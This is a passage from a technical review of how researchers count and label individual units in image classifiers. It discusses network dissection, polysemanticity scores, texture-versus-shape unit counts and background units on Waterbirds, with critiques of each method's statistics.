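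The average IoU in the vision network rose from 0.059 with one word to 0.099 with up to ten. Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the score, because a search that allows ten concepts also includes every formula with fewer. An added concept can raise the IoU even when most of its pixels lie outside the unit's mask. In the earlier example, the grass unit had an IoU of 0.087. Suppose zebras cover 1,000 pixels without grass, and 100 of these lie in the unit's mask. "Grass OR zebra" then scores 20,100 / 230,900, which is slightly higher than grass alone. An added concept helps whenever its new pixels inside the mask, divided by those outside, exceed the current IoU. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, the search will almost always find one that meets this condition.

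Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, criticise this use of one score both to choose the formulas and to judge them. In four vision networks, formulas of length three had a higher IoU than single words for at least 99.8% of units. As an alternative, the researchers calculated the share of all images matching a label in which the unit's mask overlaps the labelled area. By this measure, the single word was better for 38% of units in AlexNet and for 54% to 56% in the other three networks. However, this measure does not penalise a unit for also responding to other things.

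Counting polysemantic units still required human judgement. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen vision units with their formulas and considered 31% of them polysemantic. Given the sample size, the share in the whole layer could plausibly be 23% to 39%. The other 88 units responded to something coherent, but for 28 of these the words in the formula were not obviously related. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, but a program that counted unrelated words would have classified it as polysemantic.

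In the language model, the formulas showed that some units respond to spurious attributes. Unit 870 responds when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not, and it makes the model more likely to answer "contradiction". Another unit responds to words such as "sitting", "eating" and "sleeping" in the second sentence, and has the same effect. These words tend to appear with that answer in the training data. The formulas fit loosely, with an IoU of 0.12 for unit 870 and 0.24 for the other, so both units are active in many cases that their formulas don't cover, or inactive in many that they do.

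Later work has addressed some limits of the method. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that labels based on the strongest activations describe only a small part of a unit's behaviour, so they divide its activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. Beam search can also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to find it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human outlines with ones drawn by a model, so that users can add their own concepts. They can then search for a spurious attribute that Broden lacks, such as a colour patch beside a skin lesion, if the model can outline it.

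### A polysemanticity score

Dissection and formulas start from a list of concepts. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, start instead from the images that activate a unit. They take the 50 patches with the strongest activations and convert each to a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An algorithm then sorts the patches into two to five clusters.

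The index is the product of three scores. The first measures how clearly the clusters are separated, and the second measures how closely they follow the images' class labels. The third measures how much better each cluster matches its best description than its second-best. The researchers compare each score with results on randomised data and convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. A unit at chance on all three scores therefore has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125.

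Gupta and Kumar applied the index to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A randomly drawn unit from the last group of layers had a higher index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% in the group before it. The index was also generally higher in the last group. One of its units responded to column-like structures and to foliage, with about half of the patches in each cluster. Most units with a high index had two or three clusters.

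The index does not show how many units are polysemantic or how many concepts a typical unit responds to. The algorithm has to form at least two clusters, so even a unit that responds to a single concept is given two or more. The randomisation for the first score is also flawed because it rotates all patches together in CLIP's space. This leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the "random" data contain exactly the same clusters as the real data. The other two scores avoid this problem, and on their own they distinguished the last group's units from randomised ones 93.4% and 87.4% of the time.

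The index's ranking of units depends on details of the method. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42. Replacing CLIP's text component with another version produced values of the third score that correlated with the old ones at only 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar also edited images to test ten units with a high index. They replaced the patch that activated a unit most with another from the same cluster, and the activation rose by 0.15 relative to the unit's usual range. A patch from the unit's other cluster lowered the activation. This suggests that the difference between the clusters affects the unit, but the drop is odd for a unit that supposedly responds strongly to both. A pasted patch may activate the unit less when it doesn't match the surrounding image.

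### Do the labelled units matter?

A unit's label describes when the unit is active, not whether the network depends on it. Mu and Andreas measured how accurate each model was on the inputs that activated a given unit. In the vision network, accuracy tended to be higher for units with a better-fitting formula (a correlation of 0.31). In the language model, it tended to be lower for such units (−0.60). They attribute this to the available concepts. Simple rules about single words cannot determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that fits such a rule well probably reflects a shortcut.

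Removing units is a more direct test. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Each unit mattered for only some classes, so the damage might not show in accuracy over all classes.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) combined a removal test with a keep test on a layer of 512 units in a scene classifier. The researchers ranked the units by how much each one's removal harmed a given class. For ski resorts, they obtained these results:

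| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All scene classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| all but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

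This is the strongest evidence so far that a few units can contain the information a network needs for one decision. Removing 4% of the units would do less damage to either the distributed or the redundant layer in the earlier artificial example. The keep test is particularly convincing because the 20 units worked without retraining.

The removal test is harder to interpret. Without the top 20 units, the network may stop predicting "ski resort", which alone would give 50% accuracy, even if a retrained head could still recognise ski resorts from the other 492 units. The 20 units were also chosen for their effect on a whole class rather than on one concept. Recognising a ski resort may involve snow, slopes and buildings, so the result does not establish that only a few units represent snow.

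Choosing units by their labels can give a very different result. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, generated labels automatically. Their method writes captions for the images that most activate a unit, has a language model summarise what the captions share, and tests the candidate labels on newly generated images. One of the networks they studied was a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land cover. They removed all units in its last group of layers that shared a label:

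| Label of the removed units | Share of units removed | Average accuracy | Classes at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% | 6 of 10 |

"Fishing" was the most common label, but removing its units did not change the accuracy on any class to two decimal places. The number of units with a label can therefore be a poor guide to how important the attribute is. These units probably barely activate on satellite images, since redundancy alone is unlikely to leave every accuracy unchanged. The images used for labelling also included ImageNet and Broden, so a unit could be labelled "fishing" because of photographs unlike anything in EuroSAT.

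Bai and colleagues regard "pink" and "purple" as spurious attributes because these colours seem unrelated to land cover. The network clearly depends on the units that respond to them, since removing those units cut accuracy to zero on forest, pasture, residential areas and three other classes. But the experiment doesn't show that the network depends on these units for their colour information. The units may also encode core attributes that the labels don't cover, and removing any 30% of the active units might do similar damage. Bai and colleagues don't report a control that removes random units from this network.

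They do report a removal test for Tile2Vec, another network for aerial images. In each layer, they removed the units whose concept no other unit shared (23% to 59% of the layer) and retrained the final classifier. Accuracy was 71.63% with all units and 71.07% to 72.04% after the removals. Removing the same number of random units gave 68.96% to 70.99%. The selected units were therefore more dispensable than average, though by at most 2.6 percentage points. Randomly removing more than half of a layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so with retraining, a removal test on this network has little power to show which units matter.

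## How many units encode texture?

Network dissection is a poor guide to texture units, since raters rejected most of its texture labels. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) instead used pairs of images to estimate that, of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 692 encode texture and 349 encode shape.

Whether texture is a spurious attribute depends on the class. Texture helps define a honeycomb, but a clock can have any texture. Islam and colleagues were concerned that networks might classify all kinds of objects by texture and largely ignore shape.

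### Pairs that share one property

The researchers started with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of objects, and kept the images that contain a single object. A style transfer algorithm then repainted every photograph in each of five textures. This gave them two kinds of pairs:

- a shape pair is one photograph in two different textures;
- a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of objects in the same texture.

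For each unit, they calculated the correlation ρ between its values on the first and second images of many pairs. A unit that responds only to texture has almost the same value on both images of a texture pair, so its correlation is close to 1. If the unit's values follow a bell curve, the correlation also sets a minimum for the information that the two values share:

information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

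A correlation of 0.6, for example, guarantees at least 0.32 bits. This bound is the reason for using correlations, but the count itself does not use it.

To get from correlations to a number of units, the researchers combined them into one score S for texture and one for shape. They added a fixed score for a "residual", which stands for everything else, and divided the layer with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into shares:

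texture units = 2,048 × exp(S_texture) / (exp(S_texture) + exp(S_shape) + exp(S_residual))

### The counts

All networks in this table have 2,048 units in the penultimate layer. The last column gives the number of units that dissection labelled with a texture, material or colour.

| Network | Training images | Texture | Shape | Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 692 | 349 | 499 |
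| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 667 | 365 | 481 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 661 | 371 | 433 |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet | 825 | 284 | 592 |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet | 839 | 278 | 623 |
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet | 841 | 276 | 537 |
| ResNet-50 | stylised ImageNet | 477 | 536 | not given |
| ResNet-50 | both, then ImageNet again | 640 | 376 | not given |

BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose units each see only a small patch of the image, at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. They can't follow the outline of a large object, and they have more texture units and fewer shape units than the ordinary ResNet-50. Deeper ResNets have slightly fewer texture units and slightly more shape units. Training on stylised images, in which texture no longer predicts the class, has the largest effect, but most of it disappears when the network also trains on ordinary images and ends its training on them.

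Dissection ranks the networks similarly, except for BagNet-9, but its counts are much lower. Islam and colleagues explain that both methods depend on arbitrary settings and that each uses its own set of textures. They consider the numbers comparable across networks but don't defend their absolute size.

They also estimated the shares at five stages of ResNet-50, from the first layer to the last:

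| Stage | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, stylised | Shape, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 15.3% | 34.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 17.0% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

The training images barely affect the first three stages. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the texture share falls from 35.0% to 24.5% across the convolutional layers, then rises to 30.6% in the last layer before the head, so it doesn't always decline with depth.

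### How correlations become units

The method comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. In their printed formula, each score is the sum of the correlations over all N units, and the residual's score is N. Islam and colleagues describe it the same way. But this formula can't have produced the published numbers. With 2,048 units and an average correlation of 0.6, texture would score 1,229 and the residual 2,048, and taking exponentials of these scores would leave texture with no units.

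*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) gives a version that works, using the average correlation and setting the residual's score to 1. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), a study of video models by a group that overlaps with Islam's, also sets this baseline to 1.

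With this baseline, the formula assigns units to a factor even if the network does not use it. If the average correlation is zero for both shape and texture, each still receives 1 / (1 + 1 + e), or 21% of the layer. In a layer of 2,048 units, that is 434 units, more than the 349 "shape units" of ResNet-50. Similarly, Esser and colleagues found that a digit classifier made almost no use of colour, yet the formula assigned colour 11 of its 64 units.

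The shape count can fall below 434 because correlations can be negative. The two images in a shape pair always have different textures, so if one has the texture that a unit responds to most, the other has one of the four that activate it less. With five textures drawn evenly, a unit that responds only to texture therefore has a correlation of −0.25 across shape pairs. A layer of only such units would get 12.5% shape units and 43.7% texture units. In the first stage of ResNet-50, which has 64 units, this would round down to 8 and 27 units, or 12.5% and 42.2%. These percentages exactly match the table, so the 12.5% is not evidence that the first stage encodes shape.

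Running the formula backwards gives the average correlations behind the other counts:

| Network | Texture pairs | Shape pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| ResNet-50, stylised ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.34 |

BagNet-9 is very close to a pure texture network, although the formula gives it 276 shape units. In the ordinary ResNet-50, texture explains about 62% of a typical unit's variance. Shape explains roughly 10%, after correcting for the negative effect of texture on shape pairs. In the network trained on stylised images, the figures are about 23% for texture and 40% for shape. The two networks therefore differ much more than their unit counts suggest. These percentages apply to images repainted in five strong textures, and texture would probably explain less of the variation between ordinary photographs.

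Because the formula uses only averages, it can't show how widely texture is spread. With an average correlation of 0.62, it would give 692 texture units both for a layer where every unit responds partly to texture and for one where 62% of the units respond only to texture and the rest ignore it.

Kowal and colleagues avoided this problem with a second measure that classifies each unit separately. They compared static information, such as colour and texture in a single frame, with dynamic information, which requires several frames. A unit counts as static if only its static correlation exceeds 0.5, as dynamic if only its dynamic correlation does, and as joint if both do. For one video network, the softmax assigned 21.4% of the last layer to dynamic information, but the second measure found only static and joint units there. Some of the joint units may respond to outlines, which both kinds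 of video pairs share.

The softmax is more useful for comparing networks. Oliveira and colleagues applied it to 624 ImageNet models and obtained shape shares of 18% to 27% and texture shares of 21% to 32%. Models with relatively more shape units also tended to choose shape over texture when classifying images where the two conflict (a correlation of 0.66). Across models, each additional shape unit came with about one fewer texture unit, which the researchers interpret as competition between the two. But the shares must add up to 100%, and the residual share is always 50% to 55%, so the method itself produces much of this trade-off.

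### Keeping and removing the top units

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the units that rank highest for shape or texture matter more than others. They trained a small network, called a read-out, on the activations of a frozen ResNet-50 to mark the objects in an image. The read-out separates objects from background in the binary task, and also identifies the kind of object at each pixel in the semantic task. The score is the average IoU, in percent.

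For the removal test, they set the top 300 units (15% of the layer) to zero without retraining the read-out:

| Units removed | ImageNet, semantic | ImageNet, binary | Stylised, semantic | Stylised, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.9 | 70.6 | 53.7 | 76.4 |
| top 300 shape | 38.0 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 58.6 |
| top 300 texture | 37.6 | 66.3 | 27.9 | 55.0 |
| top 300 residual | 40.0 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 62.3 |

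Removing the shape units from the ImageNet network lowers the semantic score by 12.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the texture units and 10.9 for the residual units. A group's label therefore barely predicts how much the score falls. Without a control, it is also unclear whether removing any of these groups lowers the score more than removing 300 random units would.

Islam and colleagues conclude that the stylised network depends more on its shape units. They cite its semantic score, which drops by 11.3 points when the number of removed shape units rises from 100 to 300, compared with 8.4 points in the ImageNet network. But removing texture units from the stylised network causes the same drop over this range, from 39.2 to 27.9. Removing 300 shape units harms performance on the semantic task slightly more than removing 300 texture units does, but harms performance on the binary task less.

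The two networks also seem to have had different read-outs. Elsewhere, the paper gives the ImageNet network's starting scores for a one-layer read-out and the stylised network's for a three-layer read-out. This difference may partly explain the larger losses in the stylised network.

The keep test is fairer because Islam and colleagues trained a new read-out for each selection of units. They kept only a percentage of the units, from the top of either the shape or the texture ranking. The texture units gave better results on both tasks in the ImageNet network, and the shape units did in the stylised network. They take this as support for their view that each network relies on the kind of unit its training favours.

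This is better evidence that the rankings are meaningful, but it is odd that texture units work better for tracing an object's outline. The labels may be too narrow. In a network dominated by texture, the top texture units may be the ones that respond most consistently to any visible pattern, which would make them useful for many tasks. The test also measures what a new read-out can extract, which may differ from what the network's own classification head uses.

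### Do image classifiers rely on texture?

Much of the interest in texture units comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Since 2025, several groups have questioned this result, and some of their objections also apply to the unit counts.

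In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues suppressed one property at a time in ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness isn't inherent in the architecture.

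The pattern was different in other fields. Classifiers of aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and medical classifiers relied more on colour, so it is risky to apply a count of texture units from an ImageNet network to, say, a classifier of skin lesions.

However, the comparison between shape and texture is weakened by the unequal strength of the interventions. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture intact, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference might explain why shuffling reduced accuracy more.

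Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They suppressed texture with blur and shape with a smooth distortion of the image. Using hand-designed image features, they measured how much each change reduced the separation between 16 categories, and compared changes that reduced it by similar amounts. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that they depend more on texture after all.

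This result isn't conclusive either. The matching assumes that the hand-designed features capture the information a network would use. Blur also weakens edges, so it removes some of what Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. The two studies disagree partly because an edge a few pixels long can belong to a texture or to the outline of part of an object.

Other criticism concerns the stylised images themselves. Burgert and colleagues note that style transfer carries over colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and also fills the background. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about which texture the older test images showed. They built a new test from images that isolate either shape or texture, using 20 classes that both people and networks can recognise. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference,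 a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the older images but 0.49 with the new ones.

Islam and colleagues also made their pairs with style transfer, so their 692 "texture units" probably include units that respond to colour or to fragments of shape. The average correlation of 0.62 is still strong evidence that this network encodes the style of a stylised image. But it doesn't show that the network mainly uses texture to classify ordinary photographs, and the newer studies conflict on that question.

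The division between shape and texture may also be clearer in mixtures of units than in single units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained on the same two kinds of pairs, with "content" in place of shape and "style" in place of texture. They tried to split a layer into a content part, a style part and a remainder, first by only sorting the existing units, then by rotating the layer, and finally by using more general linear mixtures. In vision models, content and style shared many units, but mixtures of units separated them clearly.

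Saha and colleagues tested the separation by retrieving the most similar images within each part and checking whether they shared content or style. The test shows what information the mixtures of units hold, but not how much a classifier relies on them. If the separation holds more generally, someone who wants to remove texture from a network should remove certain mixtures rather than whole units.

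## How many units of a pretrained image model respond to the background?

For image backgrounds, Darbinyan and colleagues compared removing single units with removing mixtures of units. They froze three networks that others had trained on different images, then trained a linear classifier on the units in each network's penultimate layer to classify the Waterbirds images. Because the networks were frozen, their units could not adapt to the link between birds and backgrounds, as they can when a network is fine-tuned on biased images. Only the linear classifier could learn that link.

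The smallest of the convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, had 2,048 units in its penultimate layer. RegNetY had 7,392 and was trained on social media images and their hashtags, then on ImageNet. DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, had 768 (the paper gives 786, probably a misprint).

### Ranking units by the pixels that influence them

The researchers used a method called Integrated Gradients to find out which pixels influence a unit. It turns a blank image into the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the unit's value depends on each pixel along the way. Another program marked the outline of the bird in every training image. A unit's score for one image is

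score = (average of |a| over the bird) − (average of |a| over the background)

where a is the influence of a pixel on the unit. The final score is the average over all training images. Darbinyan and colleagues call it "spuriousness", although a high score marks a unit that depends more on the bird.

The score favours units that react strongly to everything. Suppose bird pixels influence unit A by 0.09 on average and background pixels by 0.01, while for unit B the averages are 0.80 and 0.60. Unit B scores higher, 0.20 against 0.08, although it is much less focused on the bird. If the bird fills a fifth of the picture, three quarters of the total influence on unit B comes from the background. A unit near the top of the ranking may therefore be strongly influenced by the background.

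### Keeping only the top units

For the keep test, Darbinyan and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the N units with the highest scores. On ResNet-50, training on the top 50 units gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than training on all 2,048, and the advantage held up to about 260 units. On RegNetY, it held up to at least 1,000 of 7,392 units. On DINOv2, keeping only the top units made the results worse.

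This table gives worst-group accuracy, with the number of units or mixtures in brackets where the researchers selected them by score:

| Input to the classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Top units | 67.7% (100) | 88.0% (350) | 79.8% (100) |
| Top mixtures after a random rotation | 55.8% (300) | 85.6% (350) | 76.6% (100) |
| Bird part of a learned linear separation | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
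| The 20 main components of that part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| All units, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

The last row, which Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound, is an estimate from classifiers trained on part of the evenly split test set. It is not a strict limit, since on ResNet-50 the version with 20 components had a higher average accuracy (93.9% versus 92.3%).

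The gain of 7.5 percentage points from keeping ResNet-50's top 100 units is well outside the variation between resampled training sets, which had a standard deviation of less than 2 points. But the gain doesn't show how many units respond to the background. The classifier improves only after about 1,790 units are dropped, whereas dropping 200 should be enough if only those 200 carried information about the background. Perhaps most units carry some of this information. It is also possible that a classifier with more inputs can more easily memorise the 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds, without learning anything from them that helps with new images.

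The background is clearly represented in this layer. When the classifier used only the 20 directions along which ResNet-50's activations vary most, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3%.

### Rotating the units

Darbinyan and colleagues also applied a random rotation to each layer, scored the resulting mixtures of units in the same way and kept the best ones. If single units encode the background, the rotation should make the scores of good and bad axes more similar.

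It did so in ResNet-50, where the top 300 mixtures gave 55.8%, less than the whole layer. The table compares 300 mixtures with 100 units, but the curves show that the original units were also better at equal N, up to about 250. A smaller classifier is therefore not automatically better. This layer's own axes also separate birds from backgrounds better than random axes do, so the background is axis-aligned to some degree.

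The evidence is weaker for RegNetY, whose original units clearly outperformed rotated mixtures only when about 150 or fewer were kept. With 350 rotated mixtures, the classifier did 2.1 points better than with the whole layer. Almost half of the 4.5-point gain from keeping 350 original units may therefore not depend on individual units, although differences of this size are close to the variation between training sets.

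DINOv2 shows little alignment. With 700 of its 768 units, the classifier reached 88.6% on the original units and 89.2% on rotated ones, about the same as with all 768. The scores also varied less between units than in ResNet-50. Three networks are too few to establish why, but one possible reason is that the main channel of a transformer has no function that acts on each coordinate separately. Another is that DINOv2 learned without labels, and Fong and Vedaldi found that concepts are more widely distributed in networks trained that way.

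Later work on DINOv2 supports the same conclusion. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, here one of 32,000 directions, or "concepts". The paper used the Hoyer score to measure how many units each concept involves. The score is 1 for a direction along a single unit and 0 for one that involves all units equally. Random directions score about 0.2, and the learned concepts scored only slightly higher.

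However, the method makes this outcome more likely. Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Real activations usually involve many units at once, so the autoencoder could hardly have learned a direction along a single unit even if the network used one.

### Why a learned separation does better

To find better axes, Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder that splits each layer into three sets of linear combinations of its units. One set predicts the kind of bird, another predicts the background, and the third helps rebuild the original values. A penalty keeps the first two sets statistically independent. The researchers repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size, because bird and background would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

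They then trained a classifier on the bird mixtures alone. On ResNet-50, this closed about 81% of the gap between the whole layer and the balanced estimate, compared with 33% when they kept the top 100 units.

Dropping units is less effective because a single unit can respond to both the bird and the background. Suppose one unit rises by 1 for a waterbird and by 1 for water, and another rises by 1 for water only. Dropping the second leaves the first, which still responds to both bird and water. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the response to the bird. A unit that responds only to the background can therefore help a classifier ignore the background, and a ranking that discards the unit removes this help.

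The autoencoder also used the background label of every training image, whereas the ranking used only the outlines of the birds. Part of the autoencoder's advantage may come from these labels and from the balanced groups.

On RegNetY, the bird mixtures did no better than the top 350 units, though the 20 main components of the mixtures did. The researchers conclude that this network's units already separate birds from backgrounds well. On DINOv2, where selecting units had failed, the bird mixtures raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points and came close to the balanced estimate.

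### How much depends on the method

These results depend on how the researchers fitted the linear classifier, which they did without penalizing large weights. Because RegNetY has more units than Waterbirds has training images, many sets of weights can classify every training image correctly, and the fitting procedure determines which set the classifier uses. Darbinyan and colleagues warn that stochastic gradient descent, another common procedure, can find very different classifiers, some with higher worst-group accuracy.

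A result on ResNet-50 confirms this. A classifier did 6 points better on the autoencoder's complete output, including the background mixtures, than on the original units, even though the two inputs should contain nearly the same information. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder happened to lose some of the background. Just re-encoding the layer helped almost as much as dropping 95% of its units.

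Attribution is also an imperfect measure of what a unit encodes. For example, a unit that detects a bird's outline depends on background pixels too. A more direct test would be to paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and compare the unit's values.

Fel and colleagues report that some of DINOv2's most important concepts for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats are active everywhere except on the animal, yet vanish when the animal is masked. A map of where such a concept is active would wrongly suggest that it encodes the background. Darbinyan and colleagues' score is less prone to this error because it measures which pixels influence a unit, not where the unit is active.

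All of their results come from Waterbirds, with its artificially combined images. They leave other datasets to future work.

### Duplicate units in ImageNet classifiers

A ranking can also mislead when several units do nearly the same thing. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found many such duplicates in an earlier study by Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi, which used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For each of the 1,000 classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five units in the penultimate layer that contribute most to the class score. Five people then voted on whether each unit showed a core or a spurious attribute, mainly by checking whether its heatmap lay on the object. They labelled 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs as spurious, across 357 classes.

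Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the five training images of a class that activate each unit most. For "badger", three of the five units had the same five images. For "groom", four units had nearly the same images, but the voters labelled three of those units spurious and one core. Three of these four votes were 3 to 2 and the other was 4 to 1, so the labels probably reflect the voters' uncertainty more than any difference between the units.

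Each class has hundreds of training images, so three units are very unlikely to share the same top five by chance. Units with the same top images may still differ on other images or matter for other classes.

Duplicates can make a count too high, because one attribute appears several times, or too low, because they take up places in the top five that could have gone to other attributes. For "hummingbird", the top five units show similar images, and none reveals the bird feeder, a spurious attribute that is at least partly visible in about 30% of the training images.

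Neuhaus and colleagues instead used principal component analysis to find mixtures of units that vary independently within a class. These mixtures were more diverse than single units. The worst class had 10 identical pairs of images across its top five mixtures, compared with 28 for the worst class with single units. In a similar network of their own, they found 322 spurious mixtures in 233 classes. This number can't be compared with the 630 because they applied stricter criteria and counted only attributes that can trigger the class by themselves.

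They then removed the positive contributions of these mixtures from the class scores. To test the effect, they collected photographs that show only the spurious attribute, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. On average over 100 classes, a real photograph of the class received a higher class probability than one of these photographs 63% of the time before the change and 76% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 points. Even the best classifiers they tested improved slightly with mixtures transferred from this network.

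More recent ImageNet classifiers also have units for the background. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a CLIP model to automatically label the units in the penultimate layer of a better-trained ResNet-50, comparing the image patches that most activate each unit with written descriptions. In all 26 classes they checked, some of the units relevant to the class matched spurious or background attributes, such as snow for "shovel". They also found over a hundred units related to dogs, but these need not be duplicates, since ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds.

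The effects of spurious attributes can also add up. Dreyer and colleagues generated images without an ox that showed a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, all of which are common in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The network's score for "ox" was clearly lower on images with only one of these attributes than on real photographs of oxen. When an image combined all three, the network ranked "ox" among its five most likely classes more than half the time.

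### Removing the background from CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested the effect of removing neurons from CLIP on Waterbirds. They didn't train a classifier, because CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. CLIP's worst-group accuracy with this method was only 22.43%. In each of the 12 layers, the researchers zeroed the neurons that were more active on water backgrounds than on land by at least a certain margin, which they chose on separate validation images.

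Worst-group accuracy remained exactly 22.43% in every layer. The identical values suggest that the search selected margins that removed few neurons or none, so the rule may be missing sets of neurons whose removal would help. For example, it ignores neurons that become less active on water, although these also carry information about the background. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was the spurious attribute for gender, removing neurons with the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to as much as 80.56%.

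Removing directions found by a sparse autoencoder worked better on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy reached 24.61% under a strict rule that also took overall accuracy into account, and 36.6% when Joseph and colleagues allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% accuracy. These percentages are consistent with a group of 642 images, so the gains amount to 14 and 91 more correct answers. Removing random directions had almost no effect. But both figures are the best of more than 30 combinations of layer and autoencoder, and some of the others lowered worst-group accuracy.

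Models of this type can reach much higher worst-group accuracy. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in CLIP and in SigLIP 2, a similar model, to make their representations less dependent on the background. On a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training image has the matching background, the method reached worst-group accuracies of 90.6% to 95.6% across three sizes of each model. These results confirm that the models encode the bird well enough for a classifier to do without the background. They do not measure how much better mixtures of units are than single units, because part of the difference from the removal test comes from using other model versions and a different way of classifying.

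## Do classifiers trained on biased images have units for the spurious attribute alone?

Darbinyan and colleagues studied frozen networks, whose units stay fixed. When a whole network is trained on biased images, its units can change, and some might come to represent only the spurious attribute. Researchers have found units in convolutional networks that seem to do this, along with many that respond to both the spurious and the core attribute. Silencing the units that seem to represent only the spurious attribute has helped only a little.

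A network relies more on the spurious attribute when fewer training images break the link between that attribute and the class. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on equal-sized versions of Waterbirds with different shares of mismatched backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 83% when half the birds in each class had a mismatched background, 74% with a quarter, 46% with the usual 5% and 22% with none.

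### Three kinds of unit

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked at single units in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained a ResNet-50 on the ISIC skin photographs, where colour patches appear only beside benign lesions, and viewed the activation maps of units in its penultimate layer. They describe three kinds:

- spurious-only units are active on the colour patch, or on other irrelevant areas such as the image border, and hardly at all on the lesion;
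- core-only units are active on the lesion even when a patch is present;
- mixed units are active on the lesion when it appears alone, but on the patch as soon as there is one.

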